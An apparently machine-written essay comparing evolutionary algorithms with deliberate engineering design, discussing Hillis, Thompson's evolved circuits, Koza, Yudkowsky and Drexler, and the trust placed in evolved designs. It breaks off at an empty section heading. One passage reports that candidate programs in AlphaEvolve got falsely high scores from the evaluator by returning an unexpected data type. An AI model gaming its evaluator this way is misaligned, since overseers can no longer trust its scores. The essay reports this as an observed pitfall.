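# Evolutionary search and deliberate design as routes to new technology and to machine intelligence

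## The question and the terms it needs

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that maintains a population of candidate designs and, over many rounds, varies them, scores them and keeps the better ones. It is modeled on biological evolution, in which inherited variation and natural selection have produced eyes and immune systems without anyone planning them. Since the 1960s engineers have used such programs to design wing sections, electrical circuits, antennas and software, and some of the resulting designs were unlike any that engineers had drawn before. The usual way of making things is deliberate design, which means reasoning toward a purpose from a model of how the parts will behave, then building what the reasoning supports.

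Selection requires a way to tell better designs from worse ones and a great many failures, but no understanding of why a design works. Deliberate designers have to understand the problem first, and can then get by with few trials because they reject most bad ideas on paper.

In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis gives a pure example of the selection route. He wanted a program that puts words into alphabetical order. His computer generated random sequences of instructions (a hundred million, by his account), kept the 10 percent that came closest to sorting, bred those by exchanging their subroutines, and repeated this for many generations. The final program sorted perfectly and, he says, more efficiently than anything he could have written by hand, but he could not explain how it worked.

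The two routes are hard to compare. In *Generic evolutionary design*, Bentley and Wakefield (1998) repeat a case from the computer scientist John Holland. An engineer typically took eight weeks to optimise the design of a jet engine turbine. A genetic algorithm (an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are strings of symbols) took two days and found three times the improvement. But people had already invented the turbine, and Bentley and Wakefield complain that systems of this type can only improve existing designs.

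The same dispute arises in artificial intelligence, where the stakes are higher. Early researchers expected to write the rules of intelligence by hand. By the mid-1990s, Melanie Mitchell (1996) reports in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, many of them thought the rules were too complex for that. They hoped instead that intelligence would emerge from many interactions among very simple rules, and evolutionary programs and networks of artificial neurons were two candidate approaches. Natural selection has produced intelligence at least once, though it had billions of years to do so. Engineers work far faster, but they draw on knowledge that earlier people gained partly by trial and error, so it isn't obvious that the two routes are separate.

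### Where the idea came from

Alan Turing mentioned "genetical or evolutionary search" in *Intelligent machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, as one way to machine intelligence alongside logical search and what he called cultural search. Two years later he compared natural selection with the judgement of an experimenter. John Koza (2010) points out in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* that Turing did not imagine a population of candidates or any mixing of two parents.

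The first engineering test came in Berlin in the summer of 1964. Ingo Rechenberg (2000) recalls a plate made of six strips joined edge to edge by five joints. Each joint had 51 positions, so the plate could take 51⁵, or 345,025,251, shapes. The task was to find the shape with the least drag, starting from an irregular zigzag. Everyone already knew the answer was a flat plate, so the experiment tested only the method. Moving one joint at a time led to an S-shaped fold and got stuck there, because shapes with more drag lay between that fold and the flat plate. Small random changes, kept only when the drag fell, reached the flat plate.

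Hans-Paul Schwefel took up the theory in a diploma thesis due at the Technical University of Berlin in March 1965. According to *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies*, his supervisor wanted to know whether the method beat classical optimisation when there were many variables, how it behaved with noisy measurements, and whether theory could justify a mix of large, medium and small mutations. Rechenberg's early version had one parent and one offspring. Holland, at the University of Michigan, added a large population and the mixing of parents, and set out the theory in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Mitchell notes that Holland originally aimed to study adaptation in nature, and that solving problems was secondary. Koza then extended Holland's method to computer programs, described this "genetic programming" in a 1992 book, and by 2010 had counted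 76 results that he rated as competitive with human work.

### One algorithm by hand

Mitchell gives a worked example small enough to follow on paper. The candidates are strings of eight binary digits, the score is the number of 1s, and the population has four members. Her example covers one round, and the table adds a second, using invented but possible random outcomes.

| Start | Score | After round one | Score | After round two | Score |
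|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000110 | 2 | 10110000 | 3 | 11101110 | 6 |
| 11101110 | 6 | 01101110 | 5 | 00110000 | 2 |
| 00100000 | 1 | 00100000 | 1 | 01101110 | 5 |
| 00110100 | 3 | 01101110 | 5 | 01101111 | 6 |
| average | 3 | average | 3.5 | average | 4.75 |

After scoring the strings, the program selects parents. Each string gets a slice of a roulette wheel in proportion to its score, so 11101110, with 6 of the 12 points, covers half the wheel. The program spins the wheel four times to choose two pairs of parents. In Mitchell's run, 11101110 is chosen twice, once paired with 00110100 and once with 00100000, while 00000110 is, by chance, never chosen.

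The next step is mixing, or crossover, which happens to each pair with probability 0.7. In the first pair, the program cuts both parents after the first digit and swaps the tails, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. Crossover doesn't happen in the other pair, so the program copies those two parents unchanged.

The last step is mutation, in which each digit flips with probability 0.001. In Mitchell's run two digits flip, and each flip lowers its string's score: 10110100 becomes 10110000, and the copy of 11101110 becomes 01101110. (At that rate, a population with 32 digits would average about one flip every thirty rounds; the example has two in one round for illustration.) The best string is now gone from the population, but the average score has risen from 3 to 3.5.

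In round two the wheel has slices of 3, 5, 1 and 5. Suppose the spins pair 10110000 with 01101110, and then pair the two copies of 01101110 with each other. Crossing the first pair after the first digit gives 00110000 and 11101110, the best string, which had been lost. Crossing the two identical strings changes nothing. Suppose a mutation then flips the last digit of one copy, giving 01101111.

Without that last flip, crossover could never have produced 11111111, because all four starting strings had a 0 in the last place and crossover only reshuffles digits that some parent already has in that place. Only mutation could supply the missing 1, and with four new strings a round it would do so about once in 250 rounds. Crossover also can't raise the average on its own, since two offspring together hold exactly as many 1s as their two parents did, so any steady rise in this example comes from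 selection. After round two, every place has a 1 in at least one of the strings, so crossover and selection could produce 11111111 without further mutations.

The program has now scored twelve of the 256 possible strings and still hasn't found the best one. A person who knows that the score counts 1s can write down 11111111 without any trials. The search is useful only when nobody has that kind of knowledge. Realistic runs are much bigger. Mitchell gives typical populations of 50 to 1,000 and runs of 50 to 500 generations or more, which means roughly 2,500 to half a million scorings.

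### Design space, representation, evaluator

A representation is the description language in which the candidates are written, here strings of eight binary digits. The design space is the set of all designs the language can express, here the 256 possible strings. The evaluator is the test, simulation or measurement that gives each candidate a score, called its fitness.

The choice of representation limits which designs a search can find. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes a robot that has to get from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two binary digits encode each move as forward, backward, left or right. A full route is 200 digits long, so the design space holds about 10⁶⁰ routes. The four directions use all the available codes, leaving none for "wait". If the robot needed to pause for a door to open, no search in this space would find the right route.

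Bentley and Wakefield list what someone has to decide before evolving anything: the allowable solutions, their coding, the type of algorithm, and the fitness function. Their own system was meant to evolve many sorts of solid object, including tables, heatsinks and boat hulls, from random blobs. They described every object as a set of rectangular blocks, with nine numbers per block and at most one flat cut through each, so curved surfaces could only be approximated. They also arranged the coding so that similar designs would lie close together, which makes it easier to find a path of small improvements from a poor design to a better one. Where they wanted a symmetrical object, they let the program evolve half of it and mirrored the rest. People, not the program, made these good engineering decisions. Researchers at the University of Cambridge who use such methods on vehicle drives and aeroengines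 add that it isn't always easy to find a coding in which the offspring of two good designs keep their parents' strengths.

People normally supply the evaluator too, even in the newest systems. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write the candidate programs, the evaluator is code that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as "typically provided by the user". According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user also writes the problem statement and a first, naive program, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator. AlphaEvolve improves whatever the evaluator measures, a point that *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) makes about its own use of the system in algebraic geometry. What the evaluator measures may differ from what the user had in mind. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*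 describes candidate programs that got falsely high scores from the evaluator by returning an unexpected type of data.

So the claim that selection needs no understanding is a bit too strong. It can work without anyone understanding the solution, but someone has to understand the problem well enough to write a language that can express a good solution and a test for recognising one.

### Three meanings of "cannot reach"

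The claim that evolution finds designs engineers cannot reach may mean that no engineer could find them in principle, that none could with realistic resources, or that none would because convention leads them to other designs. An evolved circuit can be good evidence for one of these claims without being evidence for another.

The claim about principle is very hard to defend. Whatever a search returns is a finite description in a language that some person chose, and a person could have written the same description. A defender might make the narrower claim that nobody could have had a reason to write it, because no theory available to people predicts that it would work. That claim needs an argument about the limits of theory, which a working example in a laboratory doesn't provide. Even Hillis, one of the keenest advocates of evolution, doesn't go this far. He believes that engineers could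 in principle build each piece of a thinking machine, and that it would take them three hundred years.

His figure of three hundred years is a claim about budgets, so it can change over time as cheaper computing makes search less expensive and better theory makes design easier. A proper test of such a claim would count the resources used by both search and design, including failed runs and the hours people spent on the representation and the evaluator. The turbine figures of eight weeks against two days don't show how long it took to write the software that scored the turbines.

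The claim about convention differs from the others because it allows that engineers could find the design with the resources they have. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesize that conventional methods of electronics design stay inside constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and leave most of it unexplored. They propose that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the rest. If convention is the only barrier, a single good example from outside the usual regions could be enough to lead engineers there.

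In practice the barriers of convention and budget are hard to separate, because many conventions exist to save effort. Hillis built a parallel computer with a few hundred billion active parts, and he says that the only way to design anything so complex is to split it into boxes, agree on how the boxes connect, and give each box to a separate team. That rule excludes every design in which the parts affect one another across the boundaries, and he suspects that the brain is such a design. An engineer can drop the rule, but she then has to work out how everything in the machine affects everything else, which may take more work than any project's budget allows.

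## The case that evolution reaches what engineers cannot

Hillis wanted to see a thinking machine in his lifetime, and his reason for evolving one starts from the box-by-box method that produced his parallel computer. He imagines a company engineering a mind in the same way. The project leader, someone like the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, decides that a mind needs a vision box, a reason box and a grammar box, and hands each to a specialist. The vision specialist finds that he needs a depth-perception box and a color box. The depth team then wants one box for focus cues and another for cues that come from having two eyes. Eventually tens of thousands of people are building modules. With its steps written out, Hillis's argument runs like this:

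1. People can design something as complex as a mind only by splitting it into boxes.
2. The brain doesn't seem to divide so neatly, although living things do have a rough hierarchy.
3. So normal engineering is badly suited to making a mind, and would take about three hundred years.
4. Evolution made the brain without dividing up the work, and computers are now fast enough to simulate evolution.
5. So anyone who wants a thinking machine soon should try to evolve it.

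The argument assumes that a thinking machine has to be organized like a brain, but a neatly divided machine might be able to think too. Hillis partly answers this by arguing that intelligence has so many aspects that their complexity would overwhelm engineers anyway. His case then depends heavily on the figure of three hundred years, and he doesn't say how he got it or how long evolving a mind would take.

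He says his simulated generations last a few milliseconds, but he also thinks much of human intelligence comes from culture, so a thinking machine would have to live among people. If he is right, fairly testing one candidate mind might take months of human company, and the search would lose most of its speed.

### Rules that keep circuits predictable

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, made a narrower argument about electronics. A transistor's voltage varies continuously, but digital designers treat it as a switch, either on or off, because nobody could plan a large circuit while keeping track of every voltage. The simplification works only if the behavior it ignores never affects the result.

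*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) describes two design rules that stop the brief voltages produced while transistors switch from affecting the rest of a circuit. A clock, which is a regular timing signal, makes each part of the circuit wait until the transistors have settled before it uses their output. Dividing the circuit into modules keeps the brief voltages inside one part. Both rules keep the designer's model of the circuit accurate, but a circuit can do useful work without either.

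An evolutionary algorithm needs no such model if it tests its candidates on real hardware. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose many small logic blocks can be rewired by changing the contents of a memory. The algorithm loads each candidate's settings into the chip in turn and measures how well the chip does its task.

Evolution can then use effects that designers suppress. Thompson's *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* mentions stray pulses and interference between neighboring wires. A circuit could even come to depend on a defective block, or on a delay inside the chip that nobody can observe from outside. Circuits like these are the best candidates so far for designs that nobody could have had a reason to draw.

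In one simulation he gave the algorithm 100 logic gates, each with a delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds, and no clock. The task was to produce a signal that repeated a thousand times a second. A designer would normally add a capacitor and a resistor to slow the circuit down. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell 1998) reports that the evolved circuit's signal repeated four thousand times a second, which missed the target but was about five orders of magnitude slower than the gates. The circuit combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency to produce a slow beat, as two slightly mistuned guitar strings do.

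### Kelly's generalization

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, extended the claim from brains and circuits to large systems in general. His *Out of Control* (1994) quotes Hillis as saying that engineering and evolution are the only two known ways to make extremely complicated things, and that evolution will make the more complex ones. Kelly goes further and writes that only "bio-logic" can assemble a thinking device, or even a workable system of any great size (quoted in Mitchell's 1995 review of the book).

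The part about workable systems is false as it stands, since Hillis's company designed its enormous parallel computer in the ordinary way.

Kelly's examples also support less than he concludes. In the most striking one, from *Out of Control*, Tom Ray wrote a self-copying program 80 bytes long, the shortest he could manage. He hoped evolution might trim it to 75 bytes, and the next morning he found a 22-byte version. The result is remarkable, but it compares evolution with one programmer's best attempt, and the search started from a working program he had written. By Kelly's own account, Hillis's evolved sorting program fell slightly short of the best human one.

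Mitchell believed that methods inspired by biology would be the future of computing, but in her review she complained of an "almost religious faith in evolution" and called the methods "promising but not proven". Toffoli concluded in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* that genetic algorithms had ended up with "only a modest role as design tools" in science and engineering.

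### Does engineering have to be modular?

The first step of Hillis's argument has at least one partial exception. Thompson and colleagues cite Carver Mead's analogue chips, such as his "silicon retina", as evidence that leaving digital design behind has benefits. Most of the transistors in these chips work at voltages that a digital designer would count as off. But Mead was an engineer who designed the chips deliberately. Engineers can evidently drop the digital rules when they have a theory of what happens without them. Mead's chips don't settle the much harder question of whether engineers could also drop modules in something as large as a brain.

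Hillis himself later described a second exception, a program that played the board game Go, in a 2016 Web of Stories interview, *Recreating evolution inside a computer*. People chose the number of layers in its network and the number of examples it learned from, and the program learned the rest. He calls this "human manipulation and learning" rather than engineering, and would still like simulated evolution to make the choices that people made. But if people and learning algorithms can together produce something that complex, the failure of modular engineering doesn't leave evolution as the only option, and the fifth step of his argument doesn't follow.

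The second step has a problem too, because evolution may need modules of its own. Wagner argues that traits with different functions need separate genetic descriptions. Otherwise a mutation that improved one trait would disturb many others, and hardly any mutation would be an improvement overall. Thompson and colleagues reply that the modules might lie in a circuit's behavior rather than its layout, so an engineer looking at the wiring might not recognize them.

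They also expect evolved designs to contain repeated parts. A robot whose left and right sides are alike probably needs a controller with some of the same symmetry, and evolution is very unlikely to arrive at matching halves separately. It's much easier if the genetic description covers one half and the program uses it twice. Elsewhere in the 2016 interview, Hillis also talks about modules and says that what happens inside them evolves more quickly.

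So the contrast between engineered things with modules and evolved things without them is overstated. Engineers have to decide where the boundaries between modules go before they start work, and they sometimes choose badly. In an evolutionary search, the boundaries can appear along the way. This is an advantage when nobody knows where they should go, but a smaller one than Hillis claims.

### More designs or different ones?

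As Thompson argues, evolution can use far more circuits than designers consider, but a larger space can also be harder to search. In his simulation with 100 gates, each gate could perform one of eight functions and take each of its two inputs from any of 101 sources. This gives (8 × 101²)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁹¹, possible circuit descriptions. Some describe equivalent circuits, but no search could evaluate more than a minute fraction of the distinct circuits. Thompson acknowledges the difficulty and suggests letting evolution develop reusable building blocks, which would shrink the space. This would bring back a kind of modular design, though no person would have chosen the modules.

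Reliability shrinks the space as well. A circuit that depends on the peculiarities of one chip may fail on another chip of the same model. Thompson proposes several remedies:

- vary the chip's temperature or power supply during evolution
- make the search use the same building blocks repeatedly, so that they can't depend on local quirks
- score each candidate on several chips, or in several positions on one chip
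- accept that the circuit will have to adapt again whenever someone moves it to a new chip

The first three work by stopping the search from exploiting some of the physical effects that made evolution attractive. A manufacturer who needs a million identical products therefore gives evolution much less freedom than a researcher with one chip on a bench. The circuit described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) distinguishes two tones, but according to Layzell it worked only within about 5 °C of its normal temperature.

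Layzell also describes a circuit that Koza evolved to send low notes to one loudspeaker and high notes to another. Engineers normally build such a circuit as two independent filters, one for each loudspeaker, but Koza's version has many connections between the two halves. Designing the filters separately would rule out a circuit like this. That difference doesn't make Koza's circuit better, though, and it existed only in simulation when Layzell wrote.

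People have also reached some designs that natural evolution apparently hasn't. In his Edge essay *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asks how evolution could have made such marvelous feet, claws and fins and yet missed the wheel. He answers that evolution is very good at optimizing but bad at strategy. If Lanier is right about wheels and Thompson is right about circuits, each route reaches some designs that the other misses. I think it's fair to say that evolution offers different designs, but the claim that it offers more designs would need much stronger evidence.

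### Trusting a design that nobody understands

Hillis asks whether people should let a program fly an aeroplane if a search produced it and nobody can explain how it works. He answers that passengers already do something similar, because a human pilot's brain came from a very similar process and nobody can explain that either. He says he has much less confidence in the aeroplane, which engineers designed. He remembers that on a 747 flight, Minsky took a card from the seat pocket that promised a safe flight thanks to hundreds of thousands of tiny parts all working together, and asked him whether that didn't make him feel confident.

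The analogy is a good reply to the claim that people can never trust what they don't understand. But passengers have other reasons to trust pilots. A pilot can explain her decisions, at least roughly, and she doesn't want to die in a crash. Airlines also know from long experience how people fail, for example when tired, and can plan around it.

Test results are the only evidence that a newly evolved autopilot works. Hillis could test his sorting programs fully, but nobody can test an autopilot in every combination of weather and mechanical fault. Evolving the tests too, as Hillis did, should expose more weaknesses, but only those the tests can represent.

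*A User-Centred Approach to Evolutionary Algorithms and Their Use in Industry* (Vincalek, Walton and Evans, 2021) offers a little evidence on what people in industry think. It reports a survey of 23 people, of whom 13 called themselves engineers and most of the others were students. Of the 18 who answered a question about whether they trusted designs produced by automated optimization algorithms, 13 expressed some doubt and 3 expressed outright trust. Eight said they would trust a result only if a person had verified it. Yet 12 people thought an algorithm could help their own design work.

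The researchers conclude that good results are not enough to win trust, and that the key is an algorithm that explains how it reached its result. I don't think their data support such a strong conclusion. They drew it from their interpretation of short written answers, and no participant had to choose between explanation and performance. When they asked people to rate five features of design tools, explanation wasn't one of them. The sample was also small, and at least seven of the 23 participants had a professional connection to one of the researchers.

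Many of the doubters wanted someone to check the result, by hand or with a real-world test, which can be done without explaining the result. Hillis could accept this demand, since he tests his programs too. Another respondent asked who would be liable if a design made by an algorithm killed someone, and the comparison with a pilot doesn't help much with that question.

In the Web of Stories interview, Hillis doubts that explanations will always be available. Biologists have mapped all of the few hundred nerve cells in a tiny roundworm, but he says they still can't explain how its nervous system works. He suspects that such understanding is mostly possible for simple things, engineered things and social things. If so, a company that insists on explanations will have to reject some designs that work, however well its engineers search.

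Layzell suggests that engineers could recover some of these designs by analyzing evolved circuits, finding out which electronic properties they exploit, and using those properties in conventional designs. This could work well for small circuits, but Hillis wanted to use evolution for machines too complex for anyone to analyze.

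## The case that design reaches what evolution cannot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, thinks people have little to learn from evolution about design. In November 2007 he published three essays on the subject: *The Wonder of Evolution*, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* and *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He argues that natural selection is remarkable because it works at all without a designer, but that it is slow and misses a great deal. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularized the idea of building machines molecule by molecule, argues more narrowly in the paper *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems: Contrasts in Evolutionary Capacity* that engineers can build some machines that selection can't, because no series of small improvements leads to them.

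Together they credit designers with the ability to change many parts at once, work through versions that would fail if built, carry a principle from one field to another, and reject a candidate by reasoning about it.

### Changing many parts at once

Yudkowsky considers a mutation that gives its carriers 3 percent more offspring than others have, so its advantage s is 0.03. Its chance of spreading through the population is about 2s, or 6 percent, because most new mutations die out by chance while they're rare. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone in a population of size N, or about 768 generations for a population of 100,000.

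Waiting for the mutation can take even longer than its spread. Yudkowsky estimates that a particular mutation might appear once in a hundred generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading, the average wait for one that spreads would be about 1,700 generations, and the spreading would take roughly another 900.

Evolution is even slower when parts depend on each other. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to carriers of gene A. While 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. Once everyone has A, B's chance rises to 10 percent. So B more or less has to wait for A, and any later gene that depends on B has to wait again. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can write one part to suit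 another that doesn't exist yet. He thinks people can do some things that evolution probably couldn't do in the expected lifetime of the universe. This is a claim about what evolution can do in a finite, though enormous, amount of time.

His figures describe natural populations and don't carry over to engineers' evolutionary algorithms. In Mitchell's example with eight-digit strings, the best string had twice the average chance of becoming a parent, an advantage of 100 percent. Hillis selected his sorting programs even more strictly. But stricter selection doesn't solve the problem of coordination. If a better design differs from the current one in ten places, and each change does harm without the others, random changes will very rarely find it.

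Programmers find coordination hard too. *Engineering and evolvability* (Calcott, 2014) describes programs in which a change to one part requires matching changes elsewhere. Sooner or later someone misses one, and the system stops working. The remedy is to add a step to the automated build process that makes all the matching changes from a single edit. People can change many parts at once, but they look for a way to change only one when they have to do it often.

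### A nerve that takes the long way round

Drexler observes that an intermediate design can be useful as an idea even if it would work badly as an object. An engineer can spend a month drawing machines that would fail before drawing one that works. In evolution, every ancestor had to survive and reproduce. A population sometimes gets past a worse design by luck, but the odds fall quickly as the number of such steps grows.

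The standard biological example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most muscles of the larynx (voice box). The left nerve leaves a larger nerve in the chest, loops under the aorta (the main artery from the heart) and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long, although the larynx is close to the brain.

The usual explanation begins with fish, in which the corresponding nerve runs fairly directly from the brain to the gills and passes behind an artery on the way. In later animals with necks, the heart and its arteries lay further down, while the larynx stayed near the head. The nerve was still behind the artery, so it grew longer. Each bit of extra length cost very little, whereas moving the nerve to the front of the artery would have meant rearranging the embryo. An engineer would simply have redrawn the line. Kelly makes the general point in *Out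 of Control* that the development of an embryo is full of inherited baggage, which limits what its descendants can become. Yudkowsky has another example in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he remarks that a human engineer wouldn't have built the retina backward. (In our eyes, the nerve fibers lie in front of the cells that detect light.)

The nerve's detour is good evidence that selection leaves old arrangements in place where an engineer would tidy them up, but much poorer evidence that selection could never have reached the tidy version. In a small minority of people, the artery on the right side forms differently, so the right nerve has nothing to loop under and runs straight to the larynx. It works normally, although the rearranged artery can press on the gullet. So a direct nerve is possible, but the known way of getting one moves an artery as well. A shorter nerve may also bring most animals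 hardly any benefit.

### Borrowing principles and rejecting drafts

Yudkowsky writes of "evolutions" in the plural because each species evolves separately. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes and lions get nothing from it, whereas a programmer can post her code on the internet for anyone to use. Bacteria are a partial exception. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) notes that they exchange DNA freely and that some genes pass between species. But a borrowed gene helps only a cell that can use the particular part it encodes, while a person can borrow the principle and make the part out of something else.

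Designers can separate a principle from its material, which evolution has no way of doing. According to Calcott, each gecko has about 6.5 million tiny flexible hairs on its feet, which fit so closely against a surface that the weak forces between molecules hold the animal up. The hairs are made of keratin, but engineers worked out which of their features mattered and built sticky materials with those features from carbon nanotubes and a plastic called polyimide. Yet the researchers Calcott quotes think that people might never have invented this kind of adhesive if it hadn't evolved first.

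Reasoning also makes failures less wasteful. Natural selection can eliminate a bad design only after some organism has grown it. Yudkowsky says that people can learn from a single test, find the part that caused the trouble and decide which changes to try next.

In a 1981 paper on molecular engineering, Drexler made a clever use of this advantage. Proteins are chains that fold into particular shapes, and chemists at the time were bad at predicting how natural proteins would fold. Drexler proposed that designing a protein to fold in a chosen way would be much easier than predicting how a natural one folds. A scientist who studies natural proteins has to deal with whatever evolution produced, but a designer can avoid every chain whose behavior she can't predict. (Prediction has since improved enormously, largely through machine learning.)

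Thompson criticized this habit in electronics because a designer who rejects every design whose behavior she can't predict will miss some that would have worked.

### Machines made of exactly fitted parts

In a summary of his argument quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009), Drexler says that a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates small, uncoordinated structural changes and occasionally benefits from them. By "tolerates" he means that the system still works and competes after each change. Living things have to meet this condition, but designed things generally don't have to, because a designer can change everything that needs changing before anyone builds the next version.

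The condition is very hard to meet when rigid parts have to fit together exactly. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler quotes a dictionary that defines a machine as a system "usually of rigid bodies" connected to transmit forces in a predetermined way, and he says molecular machines fit this definition well. The Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution*, a short comment on his paper, gives the example of widening a pipe from a quarter of an inch to half an inch. The fittings, valves and supports must change too, and if only some of them do, the system won't fit together. A blood vessel, by contrast, can widen slightly because the soft tissue around it gives way.

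A machine that breaks when someone alters it may still have evolved, though. Yudkowsky explains how in *The Wonder of Evolution*. Part A spreads because it is slightly useful alone, and then part B spreads because it is useful alongside A. Later a modified version of A comes to depend on B, and eventually the whole mechanism stops if any part is missing. Modern cells, for example, need DNA to store instructions and ribosomes to turn them into proteins, and neither is much use without the other. Yudkowsky thinks a single molecule, RNA, almost certainly did both jobs earlier, but badly.

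So removing a machine's parts one at a time can't show that selection was unable to produce it. A skeptic would have to show either that every slightly different machine also fails, including clumsier ones with extra parts, or that no path of working designs leads to any of the ones that work.

Which machines count as slightly different depends on the representation. The Foresight Institute's comment replies to Drexler that mutations happen in the genome, which could be so compressed that changing one bit altered the pipe, fittings, valves and supports together. Freitas and Merkle report a similar idea from John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how a machine might copy itself. He preferred instructions that describe the steps of construction to ones that describe the finished pieces. The argument from compressed genomes seems a good reply to the claim that selection can never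 produce exactly fitted machines. But the right parts have to change together, and an evolutionary algorithm may need an engineer who understands pipes to write a representation in which they do.

Readers of the Futurismic post raised a different objection. One called it a double standard to say that an organism tolerates a change if it can still survive and breed, but that a machine is broken unless it works perfectly. Another said his computer kept running with a partly defective disk. The point is fair, and evolved things can be fragile too, as Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit was. But Drexler's condition concerns changes to structure, and a computer that survives a bad disk sector might still fail if someone moved a few connections in its processor.

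Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for machines that people deliberately protect from evolving. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, he discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of any self-copying nanodevice so that changing one bit scrambles all of them. Every mutation to the instructions would then ruin the device. A hardware fault could still pass from one device to the next, and might even help. He imagines one that cuts a device's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds.

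Such a small advantage would need a huge number of generations to matter, and the devices would soon run out of material. If a device and its copies doubled in number every 1,000 seconds, then after about 190 doublings, or a little over two days, they would have to outnumber the atoms in the solar system. Competition for limited resources therefore isn't enough to produce complex designs. According to a later summary of the essay, that also requires substantial differences in traits and in reproductive success, a lasting correlation between the two, accurate inheritance, fresh variation and frequent births.

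In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler concluded that a self-copying molecular machine need not be able to evolve, and that making one able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Freitas and Merkle still recommend safeguards, such as a check that stops a mutated device from copying itself, evidently because they don't want to rely on the machines' fragility alone.

### Wheels and the bacterial flagellum

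Lanier asked how evolution could have missed the wheel. According to Yudkowsky, biologists know of three times that a fully rotating wheel has evolved. One clear case of rotation is the bacterial flagellum, a long corkscrew-shaped filament that many bacteria spin to push themselves through water. A flow of charged particles into the cell drives a ring of proteins, which turns the filament. This rotary motor has closely fitted parts, so selection can produce at least some machines of the kind that Drexler's argument suggests it can't.

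On a large animal, a wheel of living tissue would need blood vessels and nerves, which would twist as it turned. A bacterium's rotating filament is small and needs neither. A designer can avoid the problem by making the wheel from nonliving material and replacing it when it wears out. It's hard to see how a leg could evolve into a wheel through steps that were each useful, so selection may well not reach this design easily. But wheels aren't much use without flat ground or roads, and animals may lack them mainly because legs are better.

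Yudkowsky also lists steel, guns, rockets, transistors and nuclear power plants as human achievements that biology can't match. These examples are little evidence about what evolutionary algorithms can do. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, and slight progress toward reaching orbit never helped an animal reproduce. An engineer using an evolutionary algorithm can write an evaluator that scores designs on how well they work as rockets.

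### Living cells and faulty models

Evolution also still outdoes engineers in some respects. Yudkowsky concedes that people can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, and bacteria copy themselves at a tiny fraction of that size. Nobody appears to have built such a system from scratch since he wrote. Some people who build very small machines borrow parts from living things. *Small Machines*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, mentions this approach alongside the patterning methods used for microchips. Drexler also drew on biology when he argued for molecular engineering in 1981, citing the machinery inside cells as evidence that complex artificial machines were feasible.

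Yudkowsky answers that people only really began accumulating knowledge about four hundred years ago, and that the balance moves further in their favor every decade. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks cells will always be beyond engineers. It helps Drexler less, because his main example of what design can reach and selection can't is self-copying machines made of rigid molecular parts, and nobody has built one yet.

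The last reply concerns the fourth advantage, rejecting candidates by reasoning. A designer reasons from a model, and if the model is wrong she may approve a machine that fails or reject one that would have worked. Natural selection uses no model, because organisms live or die in the real world. Thompson got the same benefit by testing his circuits on a real chip. But an evolutionary algorithm that scores its candidates in a simulation, as Koza's did when it produced the loudspeaker circuit, depends on a model as much as any designer does. Engineers also test their reasoning by building prototypes, and when a prototype fails they correct the model and try again.

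## The case that engineering is itself variation and selection

An engineer's trying again after a prototype fails looks a lot like evolution. If the psychologist Donald Campbell was right, deliberate design and natural selection differ only in degree. He argued in a 1960 article, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, that every real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a means of keeping the ones selected.

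Campbell called a variation "blind" if nothing made the right answer more likely to come up than a wrong one. A blind variation need not be random. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon in a regular pattern, but it is blind in this sense because its beam goes out in every direction whether or not anything is there.

According to Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, variation and selection is the form of explanation "most suited to phenomena of fit", meaning cases where one thing suits another, as a fin suits water. Fit is common in technology. A turbine blade, for example, suits hot gas. But an obvious rival explanation for the blade is that someone knew how hot gas behaves and shaped the metal accordingly.

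### Generating and testing

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described problem solving similarly but put much less emphasis on blindness. In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, he wrote that people solve problems by trial and error, but choose their trials very selectively. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can work on one dial at a time and needs only about 500.

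The burglar still guesses blindly on each dial, but he saves effort because he gets feedback on parts of the solution. Evolutionary algorithms benefit in the same way when a partly right design scores better than a completely wrong one.

Simon later described design as repeated cycles of generating candidates and testing them. He pointed out that designers can divide the work between these two steps differently. An architect can propose only houses that satisfy the building code, or sketch freely and then reject the houses that violate it.

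### Artefacts with ancestors

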